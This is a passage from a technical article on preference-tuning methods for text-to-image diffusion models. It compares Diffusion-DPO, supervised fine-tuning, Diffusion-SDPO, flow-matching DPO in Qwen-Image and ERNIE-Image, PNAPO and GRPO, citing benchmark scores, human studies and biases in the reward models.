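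The claim that supervised fine-tuning harms SDXL is less certain. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning raised most of SDXL's scores slightly. On the HPS v2 prompts, PickScore rose from 0.2271 to 0.2277 and ImageReward from 0.675 to 0.700. Li and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each trained their own supervised models, so differences in training may explain the discrepancy. But in all three papers, Diffusion-DPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on SDXL and lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on both PickScore and ImageReward.

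These are all automatic scores. Li and colleagues ran a human study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 prompts and 1,500 judgements, but it compared their own method with each of the others and didn't directly compare supervised fine-tuning with Diffusion-DPO.

Gu and colleagues also ran a test that showed a larger gap between the two methods. They took image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and used editing models to redraw one image from each pair as a Van Gogh painting, a pencil sketch or a winter scene. The redrawn version became the winner and its original the loser, giving 10,000 pairs per style. They then used FID to measure how far each tuned model's output was from the redrawn images (lower is closer). For SDXL, supervised fine-tuning scored 16 to 28, depending on the style, while Diffusion-DPO scored 99 to 152.

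The failure makes sense because the loss rewards a growing gap between winner and loser, and a model can widen that gap by moving away from ordinary pictures without reaching Van Gogh's style. When Gu and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to models already given supervised fine-tuning on the style, its FID fell to between 20 and 26. Diffusion-DPO appears to be better at selecting among a model's existing abilities than at teaching it new ones. This also fits the results on Pick-a-Pic, where SDXL had little to learn from the images themselves.

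### A newer comparison with human judges

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran another human comparison on SDXL in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, APO, modifies the Diffusion-DPO loss to penalise errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's predictions are most sensitive to small changes. This is meant to stop training from making images look unnatural.

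Forty participants each judged 50 sets of images. Each set contained one image from SDXL, one from SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO and one from SDXL tuned with APO, in random order. Participants compared the images on prompt match, realism, aesthetic quality and overall preference. APO's images came first on all four, and participants preferred them in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality.

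Those margins are large, but they come from the developers' own test of their method. The 2,000 sets of judgements also come from only 40 people, so they carry less information than 2,000 independent opinions would. It's also unclear whether the comparison used the released DPO-SDXL. Wang and colleagues list several methods for which they loaded official weights, and Diffusion-DPO isn't among them. If they trained their own version, it could be better or worse than the one Salesforce tested.

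FID, measured on a standard set of captioned photographs, tended to rise during Diffusion-DPO training for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This doesn't mean people liked the images less, since SDXL had a worse (higher) FID than its predecessors even though human judges clearly preferred its images. A preference for dramatic, highly detailed pictures would also be expected to raise FID.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much images made for the same prompt varied, both visually and in content. Images from Diffusion-DPO varied less than those from APO on both measures, and the gap widened during training. Both models were tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety DPO-SDXL lost relative to SDXL.

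### Whose preferences the model learned

Excluding ties, the second version of Pick-a-Pic contains 851,293 preference pairs on 58,960 prompts. The labels come from users of its web app, and Gu and colleagues caution that a dataset collected this way may not reflect the range of preferences in different communities. They also found a substantial amount of inappropriate content in Pick-a-Pic and removed such prompts by hand when they built their style datasets.

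Training pools all of these choices into one model. When users disagree about a kind of picture, the majority, or the most active users, will have more influence on the result. Salesforce acknowledges that preferences are not universal, but suggests that a love of detailed, exciting imagery is common to a broad range of users. Its test with crowdworkers partly supports this, but a model that wins two thirds of comparisons still loses a third, and the total doesn't show whether those losses are random or concentrated among people with different tastes.

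Some evidence suggests that the reward models researchers use to score DPO-SDXL have more specific biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that each reward model it examined consistently scores certain groups higher when two images differ mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that adjusting images to raise their HPS or ImageReward scores turned a varied range of subjects into White ones, while raising their PickScore scores caused the largest increase in sexualised content and exposed skin.

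*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers edited individual features of face images and checked how the scores changed. The results suggest that reward models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotators' instructions emphasised personal or aesthetic taste the least. The researchers caution that some features may simply have been easier to edit well.

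Both studies tested scorers, not DPO-SDXL. Their findings are still relevant because DPO-SDXL learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, which may be partly responsible for PickScore's biases. A direct test of whether DPO-SDXL has similar biases would be to generate people with SDXL and DPO-SDXL from identical neutral prompts, then compare their apparent age, race, gender and clothing.

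## How later image models repaired and used the method

The main weakness of Diffusion-DPO is that a model can lower the loss while getting worse at denoising both images, as long as the loser's error rises more. In the earlier numerical example, tuned errors of 0.1100 for the winner and 0.1305 for the loser would still give a loss of 0.252, although the winner's error has risen by a tenth.

Training tends to drift this way because the starting model has already been trained at length to reduce denoising errors. Its error on the winner can fall only a little further, while its error on the loser can rise without limit. The same network also processes both images with the same prompt, so changes that worsen its predictions for one are likely to affect the other.

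### Protecting the winner

Fu and colleagues tracked both errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors rose. In longer runs, PickScore and HPS v2 scores climbed at first, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

Their repair, Diffusion-SDPO, turns down the loser's influence when it would harm the winner. Each training step combines two pushes on the network's weights. One moves against the winner's gradient $\nabla L^w$ to reduce the winner's error, and the other moves along the loser's gradient $\nabla L^l$ to increase the loser's. Let the loser's push have a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 in ordinary Diffusion-DPO. For a small step of size $\eta$, the winner's error changes by about

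$$\Delta L^w\approx-\eta\,\big(\|\nabla L^w\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l\big)$$

If the dot product is zero or negative, the loser's push does the winner no harm. If it is positive, raising the loser's error also tends to raise the winner's, and the winner is safe only when

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|\nabla L^w\|^2}{\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l}$$

Suppose the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 1.5, and their dot product is 1.2. An ordinary step would raise the winner's error, but a step with $\lambda$ at 0.83 or below would not.

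Computing this limit exactly requires separate gradients over all the network's weights, which made training 72% slower in Fu and colleagues' tests. They instead use $g^w$ and $g^l$, the gradients with respect to the network's two noise predictions, which training computes anyway:

$$\lambda=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

They cap $\lambda$ at 1 and set it to 1 when the dot product isn't positive. The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin that compensates for the shortcut. They set it to 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL. This version adds about one second to a 183-second training step.

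The winner's error is guaranteed not to rise only under the exact condition and for a very small step of plain gradient descent. The practical version relies on an estimate, and the released Diffusion-DPO code uses optimizers that rescale each weight's update. The safeguard still worked as intended in Fu and colleagues' runs. The winner's error dropped early and stayed low, while the loser's error fell by less, so the gap widened.

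The safeguard raised the average ImageReward of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS v2 prompts from 0.1705 to 0.6211. It raised SDXL's average much less, from 1.0159 to 1.0326, and SDXL's aesthetic score fell slightly.

Supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone had reached 0.6619 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the large gain there is less impressive than it looks. Setting $\mu$ to 0.9 also moves the method towards supervised fine-tuning, because the loser's push would keep only a tenth of its usual weight if $g^w$ and $g^l$ were identical. The safeguarded model did beat supervised fine-tuning on PickScore, CLIP and the aesthetic score, but it lost on HPS v2 and ImageReward. When Fu and colleagues held $\lambda$ constant throughout training, they got roughly two thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPS v2. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the loser's push, and the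 rest from adjusting it for each pair.

SDXL probably had less to gain because many of Pick-a-Pic's winners are worse than the images it already makes. The repair also helped Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised the model's score only from 83.72 to 83.78, while the repaired version raised it to 84.84. All of these scores are automatic.

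### Stable Diffusion 3

Developers were using Diffusion-DPO in new models well before this repair. Esser, Kulal and colleagues at Stability AI applied it to versions of Stable Diffusion 3 with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). They trained low-rank adapters instead of the whole network. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and training changes only the thin matrices. A 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix has 4 million numbers, while a rank-128 adapter for it has about half a million. The original weights don't change, so switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

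Esser and colleagues used rank 128 on every linear layer and trained for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger one. They then evaluated the larger model on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether images contain the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. These are its scores at 512 pixels:

| Skill | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
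| Single object | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Counting | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Colours | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Position | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The fall in the position score may be partly chance, since GenEval has only 100 prompts for that skill. Another plausible reason is that people choosing between pictures care more about looks than about where objects are placed. Esser and colleagues also ran a human study on 128 prompts from PartiPrompts, with about three votes per comparison, and concluded that the method worked on both sizes of model. They noted that the tuned models' images had better spelling as well as better looks.

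The effect of the tuning also persisted through distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. For SD3-Turbo, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024), in *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, trained adapters of rank 256 for 3,000 steps. They used the tuned model as the teacher, as the starting point for the fast model and as the source of its training images. Adding the same adapters again after distillation improved the fast model further. In human comparisons of one-step images, the resulting model won 56% of the time against a fast model distilled without preference tuning, a modest margin similar to the 55% that Salesforce reported for its tuned SDXL Turbo. Sauer and colleagues found a stronger effect with several steps, but they supported this only with example images.

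### The loss in flow-matching models

Stable Diffusion 3 differs from SDXL in its training objective. It uses flow matching, in which a straight line connects each image to a sample of noise and the network learns the velocity along that line. Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, works the same way, and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) sets out the corresponding preference loss. With $t$ running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the clean image,

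$$x_t=t\,x_0+(1-t)\,\epsilon,\qquad v=x_0-\epsilon$$

Let $D_\theta$ be the tuned model's squared velocity error on the winner minus its error on the loser:

$$D_\theta=\|v_\theta(x_t^w,t)-v^w\|^2-\|v_\theta(x_t^l,t)-v^l\|^2$$

$D_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(D_\theta-D_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

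This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with velocity errors in place of denoising errors, and it has the same weakness. A velocity prediction implies a noise prediction, $x_t-t\,v_\theta$, so the squared velocity error equals the squared noise error divided by $t^2$. The noisiest levels therefore count for more than they do in the loss used on SDXL.

The Qwen team also collected its preference data differently from Pick-a-Pic. It generated several images per prompt from different starting noise, and annotators picked the best and the worst. The best and worst images should differ more clearly than two drawn at random, which makes the labels less noisy. Annotators could also mark a whole group as unsatisfactory.

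Some prompts came with a reference image of the desired result. For these, annotators looked for generated images that were much worse than the reference and marked the worst one as the loser. The reference could serve as the winner, which let the model train on images better than it could generate. But the two images in such a pair differ in many ways at once, and the model may learn to avoid the loser without getting much closer to the reference, as happened in the Van Gogh experiment.

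### Anchor losses in ERNIE-Image

Baidu's ERNIE-Image, an open 8-billion-parameter model, uses the same flow-matching loss with a different repair. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the plain loss can cause collapse when the model greatly increases its errors on rejected images. Baidu's team therefore added two anchor losses, which are the ordinary flow-matching errors on the winner and the loser:

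$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.35\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^w\big]+0.15\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^l\big]$$

Here $\ell=\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\|^2$, and beta is 0.05. That value isn't directly comparable with the 5,000 used for SDXL, because the formula sums errors instead of averaging them.

The anchors are much stronger than the DPO term. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer for a pair. The DPO term pushes the winner's error down with a weight of $0.05q$ and the loser's error up with the same weight. With the anchors added, the total downward weight is $0.35+0.05q$ on the winner and $0.15-0.05q$ on the loser. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the loser's weight is always at least 0.10, so training always pushes the loser's error down too, provided the code measures errors on the same scale in every term. At the start, when $q$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.375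 and 0.125, which is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on both images with three times as much weight on the winner.

This resembles Fu and colleagues' safeguarded runs, where both errors fell but the winner's fell further. However, Baidu's anchors are constant, while the safeguard adjusts the loser's weight for each pair. Baidu's team also kept the preference stage short. It found that a few DPO steps were enough with a strong base model and reward model, which left less opportunity for reward hacking.

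### Recording the starting noise

Another repair addresses the use of randomly noised copies in place of an image's true denoising path. This needlessly discards information in a flow model, because with the usual sampler the prompt and starting noise completely determine the image, and the path between noise and image is nearly straight. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores each image's starting noise with the pair.

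During training, PNAPO draws a straight line from each image's stored noise to the image and picks a point on it. The loss is otherwise almost the same as in Qwen-Image, except that each image keeps its own noise instead of getting a new sample every time. Reusing the noise makes the estimate less random and brings it closer to what the model does when it generates images. Saving the noise adds almost no overhead, whereas Inversion-DPO has to reconstruct each path afterwards.

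PNAPO also varies beta with the stage of training and with how far apart the two images scored. Lu and colleagues report consistent gains on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with much less computation than Diffusion-DPO. But a reward model, HPS v2.1, labelled the pairs, so higher scores on similar metrics are weaker evidence than a human study would be. The method also can't use older datasets that kept only the finished images. A recorded path comes from the model that made the image, so it becomes less accurate as tuning changes the model.

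### How GRPO works

The Qwen team followed DPO with a smaller round of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that came from language models. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each with a reward model $R$, and compares every score with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their values of $A$ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the best image more probable and those that led to the worst less probable. Clipping limits how much any one update can change these probabilities.

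Like DDPO, Flow-GRPO, the framework the Qwen team used, requires each sampling step to have a probability. A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds a fixed amount of random noise at every step. It also includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is a weighted squared difference between the tuned and reference models' velocities. Diffusion-DPO has no separate penalty of this kind, which is one reason its errors can drift.

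The Qwen team chose DPO for the larger stage because it is efficient and scales well on stored data, and reserved GRPO for fine adjustments. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* ranks the finished model third of six in a human comparison run by Alibaba, behind two closed models. That ranking reflects the whole training recipe, so it is weak evidence of how much either stage contributed.

### Stored pairs and fresh images

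Training on stored pairs is simple and takes fairly little compute, and developers can reuse the data across training runs. Reinforcement learning requires generating and scoring images before training on them. The released Flow-GRPO configuration generates 24 training images per prompt, using 10 denoising steps for each.

Microsoft trained its 3.8-billion-parameter image generator Lens with DiffusionNFT, another method that learns from fresh images. This training ran for 180 steps on 64 A100 GPUs (*Lens*, 2026). With 48 prompts per step and 24 images per prompt, it used about 207,000 images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini graded each image against a list of criteria, most of them written for that image's prompt.

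The total compute isn't always higher, though. Each of Fu and colleagues' runs uses about 4.1 million pairs, which takes about 16 million network evaluations at four per pair. Generating 207,000 images at 20 denoising steps each, the default when people use Lens, would take about 4 million evaluations, or 8 million with guidance, before any training updates. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that fresh images can take more compute individually without increasing the total for the run.

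In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned using Flow-GRPO, which had raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. They generated 32 images per prompt with each model and counted an image as correct only if it met every requirement exactly.

For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model had already solved 347 of 353 prompts at least once in 32 tries. Training mostly made those successes more frequent, and one image from the tuned model was about as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. But on prompts about position, training raised the share of correct images from 16% to 94%, and the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time on 31 prompts that the original had never solved in 32 tries.

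In sharp contrast, Stable Diffusion 3's position score fell after Diffusion-DPO. But Flow-GRPO's reward came from the same detector that GenEval uses, and 41% of its sampled training prompts were about positions, while Esser and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for general human preference. The contrast is therefore at least as much evidence for training on a specific, checkable goal as for training on newly generated images.

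Exploration in GRPO is also limited because the model can't increase the random noise that makes its images differ. If it succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, about 79% of groups of 24 images contain no success, so the model can't learn from them what a correct arrangement looks like. Zhang and Liu argue that the position skill improved anyway because successes on some prompts changed weights that other prompts also use. Stored pairs can avoid this limit because the winner can come from a better model or be a reference image. But the pairs don't change as the model improves, so it may spend training steps learning to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

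Training on fresh images also gives a model more chances to exploit flaws in its reward. Zhang and Liu found that the original model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the animal instead. But all its images had the same pale background, and different starting noise led to nearly identical compositions. Its success rate fell by more than ten percentage points on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the version trained with the penalty. Even with the penalty, a measure of variety among images for the same prompt fell by a third.

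A model trained on stored human choices has no automatic scorer to exploit. But the labels still contain people's mistakes and biases, and the model can exploit the loss by raising its errors on the rejected images. Pairs labelled by a reward model, like those in PNAPO, inherit the scorer's flaws, but the set of images is fixed, so the model being trained can't generate new images that exploit other flaws.

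Developers haven't settled on one approach. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a June 2026 survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues, lists DPO, GRPO and learned reward models as standard parts of current training. The ERNIE-Image team, in April 2026, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then distillation. The Lens team, in May, went straight from main training to reinforcement learning on fresh images. These teams had different models, data and budgets, so their choices don't show which method is better.

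For some goals, neither kind of training may be necessary. Zhang and Liu found that generating eight images with the original model and keeping the one the detector scored highest recovered about nine tenths of Flow-GRPO's gain on every skill except position, where it recovered 41%. This method takes eight times as much computation for every image a user requests, while training is done only once.
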